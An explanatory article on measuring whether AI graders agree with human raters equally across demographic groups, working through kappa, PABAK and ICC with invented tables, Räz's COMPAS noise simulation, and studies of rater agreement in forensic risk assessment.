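# Do AI graders agree with human raters equally well across demographic groups?

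## What does it mean for an AI grader to be equally reliable across groups?

An AI grader is a language model or classifier that reads a text and gives it a label or score in place of a human rater. Companies and researchers use AI graders to decide whether a comment is toxic, whether a chatbot's answer is unsafe or repeats a stereotype, or which of two answers is better, because human raters are too slow and expensive for the number of texts involved. Before relying on a grader, its users normally have people label a sample of the same texts and report how well the two sets of labels match. The people's label, or their average rating, is called the human reference.

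Studies usually report agreement between an AI grader and human raters as one figure for the whole sample. It may be the percentage of texts on which the two labels match, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects that percentage for chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, compiled 13 studies that reported the percentage and ten that reported kappa, with a median kappa of 0.78. A single figure doesn't measure whether the grader is equally reliable across groups, meaning that its labels match human labels as well for texts about women as for texts about men, for example, or as well for posts by Black writers as for posts by white writers.

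### A typical validation

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven language models with about 45,000 prompts to measure how often each model reproduces stereotypes. The prompts cover nine types of bias, including caste, gender, race, religion and accent. On four of the seven tasks, a text-matching program could identify the model's choice. On the other three, the model writes free text. It finishes a sentence about a member of some group, compares two people in a short passage, or invents two people and gives one of them the lower-status job. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the seven models being tested, judged whether these free-text answers were stereotyped.

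To justify using this grader, two authors labelled 150 answers by hand, 50 per task. They agreed with the grader on the stereotype label at a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for the job assignments, 0.79 for the sentences and 0.76 for the longer passages. The two authors agreed with each other at 0.87, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that the grader was not a significant source of error.

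This is more care than many audits take, but the paper reports kappa by task and its findings by type of bias. It ranks the nine types by a stereotype score, the share of answered prompts on which a model made the stereotypical choice. The average score is 0.73 for caste, 0.61 for race and 0.58 for religion. The paper gives no kappa for the caste answers, the race answers or any single identity group. The sample could hardly support one, since 150 answers spread evenly over nine types leave about 17 for each, and caste alone covers seven named groups.

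If the grader flags stereotypes more readily in answers about caste than in answers about race, part of the difference between those scores comes from the grader, but only part, because four of the seven tasks didn't use it. Agreement may have been uneven, since the disagreements in a separate check of 200 labels clustered in borderline answers about health and party politics.

### About, by or addressed to

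A text can be linked to a demographic group through the person it is about, the person it addresses or the person who wrote it, and all three matter for grading. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for gender.

- **About.** Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave graders hateful sentences such as "I really can't stand women like you" and changed only the group named. This is an identity-swap test. Two of their four graders missed the hate noticeably more often when the sentence was about women.
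- **By.** A post in African American Vernacular English may be about the weather, and a grader may still treat it differently because of how its author writes. Wang and Song cite earlier findings that deployed classifiers flag this dialect too often.
- **Addressed to.** Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, compared a chatbot's replies to the same request from users with different names. If the chatbot advises Mary to be a nurse and John to be a doctor, the AI grader has to decide whether the pair of replies reinforces a harmful stereotype.

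The author, recipient and subject of a message can each belong to a different group, as when a woman writes to her brother about immigrants. Anyone who claims that a grader is equally reliable across groups therefore has to specify which of these roles they mean.

The rater's group is separate from the group of the person the reply was for. Eloundou and colleagues balanced their human raters by gender or race when they checked the grader's labels, which affects what the human reference represents but not whom the replies were for.

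### From a two-by-two table to the statistics

Suppose a person and a grader each label the same 100 texts as harmful or not harmful.

| | Human: harmful | Human: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: harmful** | a = 16 | b = 6 |
| **Grader: not harmful** | c = 4 | d = 74 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of texts that receive the positive label. Here it is (a + c)/n, or 20%, by the human's labels and (a + b)/n, or 22%, by the grader's. Observed agreement is the share of texts on which the two labels match, (a + d)/n, or 90%. Sensitivity is the share of human-positive texts that the grader also marks positive, a/(a + c), or 80%. Specificity is the share of human-negative texts that the grader also marks negative, d/(b + d), or 92.5%. This grader misses one in five harmful texts, but agreement is still 90% because most of the texts are harmless and easy to agree on.

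Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by luck. Räz (2024), in *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset*, a study of software that predicts reoffending, sets out the standard formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from the two base rates. If the raters labeled texts independently, both would mark a text harmful 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of the time and harmless 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of the time, so they would agree by chance 66.8% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved, which here is (0.90 − 0.668)/(1 − 0.668), or about 0.70.

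PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, removes the influence of the base rates. It replaces a and d by their average, and b and c by theirs. Chance agreement then always equals one half, and the formula shrinks to:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

PABAK measures how often the raters agree, on a scale where agreeing half the time scores zero. For the table above, PABAK is 0.80.

Kappa and PABAK apply to labels. For scores, such as a toxicity rating from 0 to 5, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form:

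ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

The variance of interest is the real difference between one text and another. The unwanted variance comes from raters who score at different levels and from noise. ICC thus measures how much of the spread in the scores is due to the texts. To calculate it from data, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this version for n texts and k raters:

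ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E))

Here I, R and E are the mean squares for items, raters and residual error, quantities that a standard analysis of variance produces.

One table has now given 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 for the same grader on the same texts. A reliability gap is a difference between two groups of texts in one of these statistics, and it means little until the statistic has a name, the more so because two statistics can disagree about which group is worse off. Real validations differ by as much. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 10 percentage points on average on one benchmark and by 39 on another. (Chance correction probably does not explain all of the 39. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human raters called a tie.)

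### Consistency, agreement, accuracy and severity

People use "reliable" for at least four properties of a grader, and a grader can have one without the others.

Self-consistency means that a grader gives the same text the same label each time. Kumar and colleagues ran 200 answers through their grader twice and got the same stereotype label for 94% of them. But graders can also be inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Llama 3.1's agreement with itself across three runs on a set of chatbot answers was only 0.265, on a scale where 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. A self-consistent grader can still disagree with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B, a small older model, score 300 answers three times each. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of the answers, yet the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.275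 with the average of nine human raters. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967, so disagreement among them cannot explain the low figure. Newer graders should do better than 0.275, but repeated scoring will not reveal an error that a grader makes every time.

Kappa, PABAK and ICC measure agreement with people when one of the raters is human. The limit on this agreement, called the human ceiling, is how well human raters agree with each other on the same texts. For Kumar and colleagues, the ceiling was 0.87, so their grader's 0.79 was closer to the limit than a comparison with a perfect 1 would suggest.

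Accuracy is agreement with a known right answer. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reserves "validity" for comparison with a gold standard and "reliability" for comparison with another rater. Wang and Song could report accuracy because their test sentences came with fixed labels. There is no such standard for whether a paragraph of free text is stereotyped. In that case, sensitivity and specificity treat the human label as correct, so any error in that label counts against the grader.

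Severity is how much it takes before a rater assigns the more hateful or harmful category. A more severe rater therefore flags less, which is the reverse of what the word suggests in ordinary speech. The usage comes from Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of questions from the habits of the people marking them. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech with this model:

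log-odds of the more hateful category = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the survey question is to endorse, α is the rater's severity and τ is the threshold between neighbouring answers. All nine language models tested were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. A scale built from the models' ratings alone still ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

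A grader can rank texts in the same order as a person and still disagree with that person on every score. For example, a person and a grader might each score three texts for harm from 0 to 5.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Grader** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The grader always scores one point higher than the person. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is exactly 1, since it ignores a constant shift. But the grader never gives a text the same score as the person, and the ICC formula above, which measures absolute agreement, gives 0.67. With a shift of two points it would give 0.33. Another version of the ICC measures only consistency, which ignores a constant shift, and stays at 1 in both cases. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when they differ, because a gap between them indicates a systematic shift. The shift matters once someone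 applies a cut-off. If an audit counts every score of 3 or more as harmful, the person flags one text and the grader flags two.

Now suppose the grader adds its extra point only to texts about women. Its scores still correlate perfectly with people's scores among texts about women and among texts about men, so comparing the correlations would show no reliability gap. But the audit would report texts about women as one point more harmful than people rate them.

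### How one figure hides a group

Observed agreement for a whole sample is an average weighted by group size. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts are about a small minority, and the grader agrees with people on 60% of those 50 and 90% of the rest. Overall agreement is then 88.5%, compared with 90% if the grader had done equally well on both. Few readers would notice that 1.5-point difference, even though agreement is 30 points lower for the minority.

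Li and colleagues measured something similar across types of task instead of demographic groups. They compared the average score of six AI graders with the average score of twelve human raters, on a scale from 0 to 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two averages was 0.853 when six benchmarks were pooled, but 0.517 on one of them, a set of open-ended chatbot answers. They call this effect a "reliability illusion". Each benchmark had 25 texts, so the figures for individual benchmarks are rough.

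A pooled agreement score can completely hide a grader's failure to judge texts within each group. Suppose people mark 10 of 100 texts about group A as harmful, and 90 of 100 texts about group B. A grader that flags every text about B and none about A matches the human label on 180 of the 200 texts, for a pooled kappa of 0.80. Its kappa within each group is zero, because it gives every text in the group the same label. These base rates are extreme, and nothing suggests that GPT-5.4-mini graded stereotypes this way, but a pooled kappa of 0.79 could not rule it out. About 17 answers per type of bias would also be too few to tell us much. If the grader and human agreed on 15 of 17, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would run from roughly 66% to 97%.

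## What did the study of risk instruments find?

The obvious remedy for a pooled figure is to calculate agreement separately for each group. Räz did this for predictions of reoffending, in a simulation. It had no human raters and used logistic regression, a standard statistical model, in place of COMPAS, the risk instrument in the paper's title. He added errors to white and non-white defendants' records at the same rate and measured how much the predictions changed. Predictions for non-white defendants were less reliable than those for white defendants by one agreement statistic, but more reliable by another.

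COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from a questionnaire of more than 130 items. People fill in such questionnaires from interviews and case files, and they make mistakes. The scores can affect decisions such as whether to release someone on parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software of this kind was biased against Black people, and the dispute that followed was mostly over whether the predictions were right. Räz studied the stability of the predictions, asking whether, when two people rate the same defendant and one of them makes mistakes, the prediction changes more often for one race than for the other.

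### How the simulation worked

Räz used ProPublica's dataset of 6,167 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 2,100 were white and 4,067 non-white. It records each person's age, sex, type of charge and number of earlier offences, and whether police arrested them again within two years. It doesn't contain the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, so he trained his own model on the available data.

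1. He divided the defendants into five parts and trained the model on four of them at a time, keeping the fifth for testing. This gave five models, and his results are averages over the five.
2. He copied the test records and corrupted a share p of the entries in the copy. The original records play the first rater and the corrupted copy plays the second. Where an entry was yes or no (sex, felony charge, misdemeanour charge), he flipped it. Where it was a number (age, prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences), he added a random whole number, usually small, that could be positive or negative.
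3. He ran the model on both versions, so that every defendant had two predictions.
4. He separated the defendants by race and calculated kappa, PABAK and the ICC for each group.

He repeated this for every value of p from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.01, and for numerical errors with a variance of 1, 5 or 10. With p at 0.2 and a variance of 5, for example, a fifth of the entries receive an error, and a typical numerical error is about two. A variance of 1 adds very little error, because 38% of the random numbers round to zero and change nothing.

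Both groups received the same level of noise, so the second "rater" has no racial bias by construction. Any gap has to come from how the model responds to mistakes in each group's records. With real raters, it would be hard to tell a prejudiced rater from an instrument that is more sensitive to mistakes about some people. But the simulation can't test whether real raters make more mistakes about one group.

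### Which group came out lower

Agreement fell for both groups as the noise increased. The table shows which group had the lower agreement for the same noise.

| Variance of numerical errors | Kappa | PABAK | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no systematic gap | non-white lower | white lower |
| 5 | white mostly lower, by a small margin | non-white lower | white lower |
| 10 | white lower | non-white lower | white lower |

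Kappa and PABAK use the same pairs of yes-or-no predictions here, so differences in the data can't explain their disagreement. The ICC uses the model's risk scores before they are converted to yes-or-no predictions.

Räz called a gap systematic if one group was lower at most or all of the 31 noise levels. This is a reasonable way to read a simulation, but the levels are not independent tests, because they reuse the same defendants and the same five models. He plots the gaps as curves without giving their sizes in numbers, and he warns that a systematic gap can be too small to matter in practice.

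He then changed the kind of error. In the main experiments, a corrupted record could show a negative number of prior offences or an age below 18. When he reset such values to the lowest possible one, the overall pattern held, but the PABAK gap closed as the errors got larger. When he corrupted only the numerical entries, the kappa and PABAK gaps were still in opposite directions at a variance of 1. Larger errors slightly widened the kappa gap and narrowed the PABAK gap. When he corrupted only the yes-or-no entries, he found no systematic kappa gap, and the PABAK gap was wider than in the main experiments.

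The ICC result is the most stable of the three, while the PABAK result depends heavily on where the errors are. The PABAK gap was widest when the errors changed the defendant's sex and the type of charge. A real assessor would seldom get a defendant's sex wrong, let alone in three cases out of ten, so I would not put much weight on the width of that gap. The finding that the gap changes direction between statistics is more robust.

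### Räz's explanation

The model predicted reoffending for a larger share of the non-white defendants than of the white defendants, which Räz attributes to historical inequalities that the data reproduce. Kappa's correction for chance depends on this share. The more one label dominates a group, the larger the correction and the more each changed label lowers kappa. PABAK applies the same correction to every group.

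To check that this was the cause, Räz used a formula that connects the two statistics and applied PABAK's two corrections one at a time. The result stayed close to kappa when he corrected only for the difference between the two raters' base rates, but came close to PABAK when he corrected only for prevalence. The prevalence correction was larger for white defendants, whose rate of predicted risk was lower. Räz therefore thinks kappa understates how reliable the predictions for white defendants are.

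This explains why kappa and PABAK differ, but not why PABAK shows a gap. PABAK depends only on how often the two predictions match, so the noise must have changed more labels among non-white defendants. Räz attributes such effects to differences in the groups' features and compares them to mistakes in marking an exam. One answer wrongly marked down may slightly lower an excellent student's grade, but it may mean that a weak student has to repeat the year. Likewise, if the model labels everyone with a risk score above 0.5 as a future reoffender, an error that adds 0.1 changes the label of a person at 0.45 but not that of a person at 0.20. Non-white defendants probably had more scores near the cut-off, though Räz does not report the figures that would confirm it.

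He is less sure about the ICC. He conjectures that prevalence is the cause here too, because White defendants had lower average scores and an earlier study had found that the ICC rises as prevalence approaches one half. He knows of no version of the ICC that corrects for prevalence. The definition of the ICC suggests another possible explanation. If one group's scores lie closer together, the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of their variance, which lowers the ICC.

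His recommendation is to report PABAK beside kappa, together with two numbers that show how far kappa has moved for reasons other than disagreement:

prevalence index = (a − d) / n

bias index = (b − c) / n

The letters refer to the cells of the earlier two-by-two table of 100 texts, where a = 16, b = 6, c = 4 and d = 74. That grader's prevalence index is −0.58 and its bias index is 0.02. The grader and the person flag texts at nearly the same rate, but most of the texts are harmless, which is why kappa was only 0.70 when PABAK was 0.80. A comparison of groups requires calculating both indices for each group.

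### Is an unreliable prediction an unfair one?

It may seem odd to treat inconsistent ratings as a matter of fairness, since a careless rater can harm anyone. Räz (2023), in *Inter-Rater Reliability is Individual Fairness*, argues that they are one, using a definition that computer scientists proposed in 2012. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar predictions:

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

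Here x and x′ are the recorded features of two people, f is the instrument, d is the distance between the people, and D is the distance between their predictions. The distance between the predictions must be no greater than the distance between the people.

Räz applies the condition to individuals instead of their recorded features. He uses the simplest possible distance d, which is 0 between a person and themselves and 1 between any two different people, and he scales D so that it never exceeds 1. The condition then always holds for two different people. When two raters assess the same person, d is 0, so the two predictions must be identical. Individual fairness in this sense fails for a person exactly when the two raters' assessments lead to different predictions.

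The proof is short because the result follows mostly from the definitions. These distances allow any difference in treatment between two different people, however alike they are. An instrument that labelled every non-white defendant high-risk and every white defendant low-risk would pass, provided that the raters always recorded race in the same way. Räz accepts that consistency is a limited requirement. Two raters can agree on a false description of someone, and an error in the record may not change the prediction. He also notes that a stricter distance would bring back comparisons between different people.

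The fairness argument also bears on the conflicting results. If a person is treated unfairly when they receive two different predictions, the share of a group treated unfairly is one minus observed agreement. PABAK is a rescaling of observed agreement and kappa isn't, so for yes-or-no predictions the argument favours PABAK, by which the non-white defendants were worse off. Räz does not draw this conclusion, and regards both kappa and the ICC as suitable ways to add up fairness violations.

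In the simulation paper, he distinguishes this kind of unfairness from direct discrimination, in which a rater deliberately treats one group differently. A rater who makes the same mistakes about everyone does not discriminate directly, even if the mistakes do more damage to one group. The damage may still need a remedy, and one he considers is an instrument with fewer inputs. Fewer inputs leave fewer chances for error, but a mistake in any remaining input matters more.

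### How far to trust the simulation

Räz describes the experiments as a proof of concept. They use neither the real instrument nor its questionnaire. He calls the noise "somewhat ad hoc" and can't rule out that the noise scheme produced some of the differences between the statistics. The simulation draws errors in age and in the number of juvenile felonies from the same distribution, although an error of three is small for age in years and very large for a felony count.

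The uncorrupted records are also flawed. *It's COMPASlicated*, a critique of this family of datasets, found numerous measurement biases and errors in them. The simulation treats the uncorrupted records as the first rater's correct work and measures only the effect of the added errors.

Real errors are also unlikely to fall evenly across the items. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* explains that raters agree less on items that need interpretation, such as antisocial personality traits, than on an official criminal record. Agreement also depends on how much information raters have. In a study that *Psychometric properties of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment* reviews, the second rater had only the first rater's notes, and the ICC was 0.29, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 in most studies that scored the instrument by adding up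 its items. If case files were thinner for one group, raters could disagree more about that group, and an assumption of equal noise would not account for this.

Räz suggests improving his method by having several people rate a small sample of real cases, measuring which items they get wrong and how often, and then simulating those errors on a larger dataset. This would keep the main advantage of a simulation, its large sample, but replace the invented errors with observed ones.

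### What is known about real raters

The simulation addresses a question on which there is very little evidence. Räz cites a survey of American risk instruments in which two of 53 studies reported inter-rater reliability. For COMPAS, he found one study of whether repeated assessments gave the same result, and none that compared different raters. Time is a likely reason, since a single COMPAS assessment can take up to an hour and a reliability study needs at least two assessments of each person. Studies of other instruments can be very small. Portland State University's *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* describes one with four student raters and nine recorded interviews, far too few to divide by race or sex.

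Räz knew of no empirical study that had found a systematic reliability gap between social groups. I think this is only weak evidence that no gaps exist, because most of the studies he lists didn't test for them. One calculated ICC and kappa for two instruments but did not report either by race. Another found that minorities scored higher on seven of eight risk factors and found no evidence that biased scoring was the cause, but it did not measure agreement between raters.

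He also cites an experiment by Venner and colleagues (2021), who found no evidence of cultural bias in ratings with a screening tool for young offenders. Psychology students scored a written case about a young person whose background was South Sudanese, Indigenous or Anglo-Australian. The experiment tests whether average scores differ by background. Raters could show no such difference and still disagree with one another more about Indigenous youths, if some scored them too high and others too low. The same four researchers reviewed the wider literature in *Cross-cultural reliability and rater bias in forensic risk assessment* (2021). They found little research on rater bias and concluded that risk assessment may be vulnerable to it.

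At least one earlier study did find a gap between the sexes. In 2016 Debbie Green and colleagues had graduate students rate the files of 100 men and 24 women whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity. The students used the HCR-20 Version 3, a 20-item guide to the risk of violence. They tended to agree more when rating men, according to Palo Alto University's *Gender Not a Significant Moderator for Predicting Violence in Insanity Acquittees*, and Green's team asked whether raters interpret the scoring guidelines differently for women. The comparison is rough because the sample included only 24 women. The women scored higher than the men on relationship problems and trauma and lower on violent attitudes, so a difference in base rates or in the spread of scores could account for part of the gap in agreement.

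Gunenc, Fitton and Beazley (2024) repeat this finding in *Use of the HCR-20 Version 3 with Women*, a review of what is known about women. They found 45 studies that included women but excluded 34 because those studies reported too little about the women separately. Green's is the only comparison of rater agreement by sex that they describe.

Research since 2024 seems to have added no new agreement figures by race, sex or Indigenous status, though some may sit unnoticed inside larger studies. Several recent papers come close and compare something else:

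- *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth* divides its results by the raters' profession and workplace. On one item, the ICC was 0.98 among physicians and psychologists and 0.72 among other staff. These are groups of raters, and the young people's own groups don't enter into it.
- *Validation of the Violence Risk Scale for Australian male prison populations* compares Aboriginal and non-Indigenous men on how well the scale predicts violence. Aboriginal men were significantly more likely to be in the high-risk category. This is the kind of difference in base rates that separated kappa from PABAK in the simulation, so a future comparison of rater agreement between these groups could run into the same conflict.
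- *Associations Between Race and Violence Risk Appraisals Using Structured Professional Judgment* found that being Indigenous predicted a high-risk rating on a Canadian sample's partner-violence assessments, even after controlling for risk factors and criminal history. The association disappeared after controlling for scores from a purely statistical instrument. Again, the study is about how high the ratings are, and raters can agree perfectly on ratings that are too high.

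Gina Vincent, who studies these instruments, nevertheless told Policy Research Associates (2024) that for a good, well-validated one, "race is not going to impact the scoring of it at all". *Probation Officer Assessments of Risk When the Youth Look Different* (Munoz, Perrault and Vincent, 2020), a field study she co-wrote, compared officers' risk decisions about young people of their own race and of other races. It covered 1,308 youths and 137 officers in five American states. Slides on the study from UMass Chan Medical School (2021) give the officers' agreement by state, with ICCs from 0.71 in Louisiana to 0.95 in Mississippi. These are good figures, but 60% of the youths were Black and 38% white, and a single ICC for each state can't show whether officers agreed equally well about both groups.

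If raters agreed less about one group, that group would probably get less accurate predictions. The Bureau of Justice Assistance reports a Minnesota study by Duwe and Rocque (2017) that compared manual and automated scoring of an instrument. Among men, prediction got worse as raters disagreed more. Even where the ICC was between 0.60 and 0.74, a range that researchers usually call good, manual scoring had an AUC 0.05 lower. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.) Duwe and Rocque estimated that this would add more than 1,000 errors a year among about 8,000 people leaving prison.

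With better reporting, researchers could answer some of these questions without collecting new ratings. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a recent systematic review, could not combine results on agreement between raters because only one tool had figures from more than one study, and those studies omitted the standard errors and the percentage of agreement. Without that percentage or the underlying table, nobody can calculate PABAK and check whether it and kappa show lower agreement for the same group.

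## Why can two agreement statistics point to opposite groups?

Räz traced the conflict between kappa and PABAK to how they correct for chance agreement. Kappa's correction grows when one label dominates a group, while PABAK's stays the same. A grader can therefore have a lower kappa for one group than for another even if it disagrees with people less often about the first.

In this invented example, a person and an AI grader each label 1,000 texts about group A and 1,000 about group B as harmful or not harmful.

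| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 360 | 40 |
| Only the human flags | 40 | 10 |
| Only the grader flags | 60 | 48 |
| Neither flags | 540 | 902 |

The human flags 40% of the texts about group A and 5% of those about group B. The usual statistics are as follows.

| Statistic | Group A | Group B | Better for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.94 | B |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.88 | B |
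| Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | 0.55 | A |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 | B |
| Share of grader flags that the human confirms | 0.86 | 0.45 | A |

An auditor who calculated only PABAK would report that the grader is less reliable for texts about group A, but one who calculated only kappa would report a much larger gap in the other direction. As in Räz's simulation, kappa is lower for the group with the lower base rate.

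The grader also has a higher rate of one type of error on group B and of the other type on group A. It misses 20% of the harmful texts about group B, against 10% for group A, but it wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless texts about B, against 10% for A. Even with this lower false-alarm rate, the human confirms fewer than half of its flags on group B, because 950 of the texts about B are harmless and only 50 are harmful.

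Both statistics fit one formula:

statistic = 1 − (observed disagreement / reference disagreement)

Kappa divides the actual number of disagreements by the number expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. Group A has 100 disagreements where chance would give 484, or 21%, so its kappa is 0.79. Group B has 58 where chance would give 129, or 45%, so its kappa is 0.55. PABAK divides by 500 in both groups instead. The results are 20% for group A and 12% for group B, so PABAK is 0.80 and 0.88.

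Group B has 42% fewer disagreements than group A, but the number expected by chance is 73% lower. When one group has fewer disagreements than another, but its expected disagreements are lower by a larger percentage, kappa and PABAK rank the two groups in opposite orders.

Kappa for group B can't reach 0.79 at these flagging rates. The human flags 50 texts and the grader flags 88, so they must disagree on at least 38. Even if the grader flagged all 50 texts that the human flagged, kappa would be 0.71.

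### The formula that connects them

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, who proposed PABAK in 1993, also worked out how it relates to kappa. This is the formula that Räz used:

kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

In the table above, the prevalence index (PI) is (both flag − neither flags) / n, and the bias index (BI) is (only the grader flags − only the human flags) / n.

The identity follows from the definition of kappa in a few lines. Let p be the share of texts the human flags and q the share the grader flags. Then PI = p + q − 1 and BI = q − p. Chance agreement, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), works out to (1 + PI² − BI²)/2. Putting this into the formula for kappa and doubling the top and bottom gives the identity. For the two groups:

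| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| PABAK | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| PI | −0.180 | −0.862 |
| BI | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| PABAK − PI² + BI² | 0.768 | 0.142 |
| 1 − PI² + BI² | 0.968 | 0.258 |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The formula for kappa subtracts PI² from both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction below one, which makes the fraction smaller. PI² is only 0.03 in group A, but it is 0.74 in group B, where subtracting it leaves both the numerator and the denominator small. Setting PI to zero would raise group B's kappa to 0.88, the same as PABAK, while setting BI to zero would hardly change it. The low base rate therefore explains nearly all of the difference between the two statistics in group B.

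BI² has the opposite sign, so kappa rises when the raters flag at different rates. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) establishes this for any number of categories. The effect in group B is tiny, since kappa would be 0.549 if the 58 disagreements were split evenly between the human and the grader, and 0.554 if the grader alone had flagged all 58. But audits are often meant to detect a grader that flags one group's texts too readily. Kappa barely responds to this problem and moves slightly in the wrong direction, so auditors also need to look at the bias index.

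### One grader at several base rates

Suppose a grader has the same error rates for every group, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.90, and the groups differ only in their base rates.

| Base rate | Kappa | PABAK | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes the same pattern for observers who are right with a fixed probability. Predicted kappa is highest when half the true answers are "yes" and falls steeply as that share approaches 0% or 100%. A kappa of 0.79 for one group and 0.43 for another therefore does not prove that the grader's error rate differs between them.

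PABAK looks immune to the base rate in this table, but only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. In general:

observed agreement = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

A grader that recognises harmless texts better than harmful ones will agree with people more often about groups whose texts are mostly harmless. PABAK rises with observed agreement, so it is also higher for those groups. The "prevalence-adjusted" in its name refers to the correction for chance, which doesn't remove this effect.

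Group B's higher PABAK could come from its base rate in the same way. We can check by holding each group's sensitivity and specificity fixed and recalculating both statistics at the other group's base rate.

| | At a base rate of 40% | At a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's error rates | kappa 0.79, PABAK 0.80 | kappa 0.43, PABAK 0.80 |
| Group B's error rates | kappa 0.77, PABAK 0.78 | kappa 0.55, PABAK 0.88 |

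The conflict mostly disappears if the same share of texts is harmful in both groups. Both statistics would be slightly better for group A if that share were 40%, and better for group B if it were 5%. They would still disagree if it were between about 29% and 33%, but by very little. The statistics rank the groups in opposite orders in the original data mostly because 40% of group A's texts were harmful, compared with 5% of group B's.

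This recalculation assumes that error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, but they may not. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig studied this problem in medical tests and found that whatever makes a disease more common in a subgroup can also change the test's sensitivity and specificity. Similarly, one group might attract abuse that is both more frequent and cruder. Cruder abuse is easier to recognise, so whatever raised the base rate would also raise the grader's sensitivity.

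### The same problem with scores

The ICC depends on how much the texts in a group differ from each other, much as kappa depends on the base rate. Suppose two raters score texts for harm from 0 to 1, and each rater's scores have random noise with a variance of 0.04 in both groups. The true scores have a variance of 0.16 in group A and 0.06 in group B.

ICC for group A = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80

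ICC for group B = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60

The raters' scores are equally far apart in both groups, with a typical difference of about 0.28. The ICC is lower for group B only because its texts are more alike. Even if group B's noise variance were a quarter lower, at 0.03, its ICC would be 0.67. The noise variance would have to fall to 0.015 for group B's ICC to match group A's.

Yes-or-no labels work the same way. If we code them as 1 and 0, labels with a base rate of p have a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 40% and 0.0475 at 5%. When both raters flag at the same rate, the disagreement expected by chance is twice this variance. Kappa and the ICC are therefore similar, since both compare disagreement with the spread of the labels or scores.

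This could explain why Räz found a lower ICC for white defendants. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), so a group with a lower average, as the white defendants had, has less room for spread. Räz's conjecture that prevalence caused the gap may therefore describe the same mechanism as the variance-ratio explanation. However, the earlier study he cites in support concerned yes-or-no outcomes, where the base rate determines the variance, while the average of risk scores only sets an upper limit on it.

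Räz added equal noise to both groups' records, but that doesn't necessarily make the noise in their scores equal. In logistic regression, a given error in the record moves a score near 0.5 further than a score near 0 or 1. Non-white defendants probably had more scores in the middle, so the noise in their scores was probably larger, which by itself would lower their ICC. For the variance ratio to explain the result, their true scores must have varied enough to outweigh this. Räz doesn't report the variances, but anyone could run his published code and compare, for each group, the variance of the original scores with the average squared change caused by the errors.

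### Is dependence on the base rate a defect?

Statisticians have argued about this since at least 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti described two "paradoxes" of kappa. The first is that kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* illustrates this with two tables of 100 cases, each with agreement on 85. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, but 0.32 in the table where the raters agree on 80 "yes" cases and 5 "no" cases. The second paradox, the effect of BI², is that kappa can be higher when raters differ more in how often they say "yes". With agreement fixed at 60%, kappa is 0.13 when the raters say "yes" to 60% and 70% of the cases, but 0.26 when they say "yes" to 60% and 30%.

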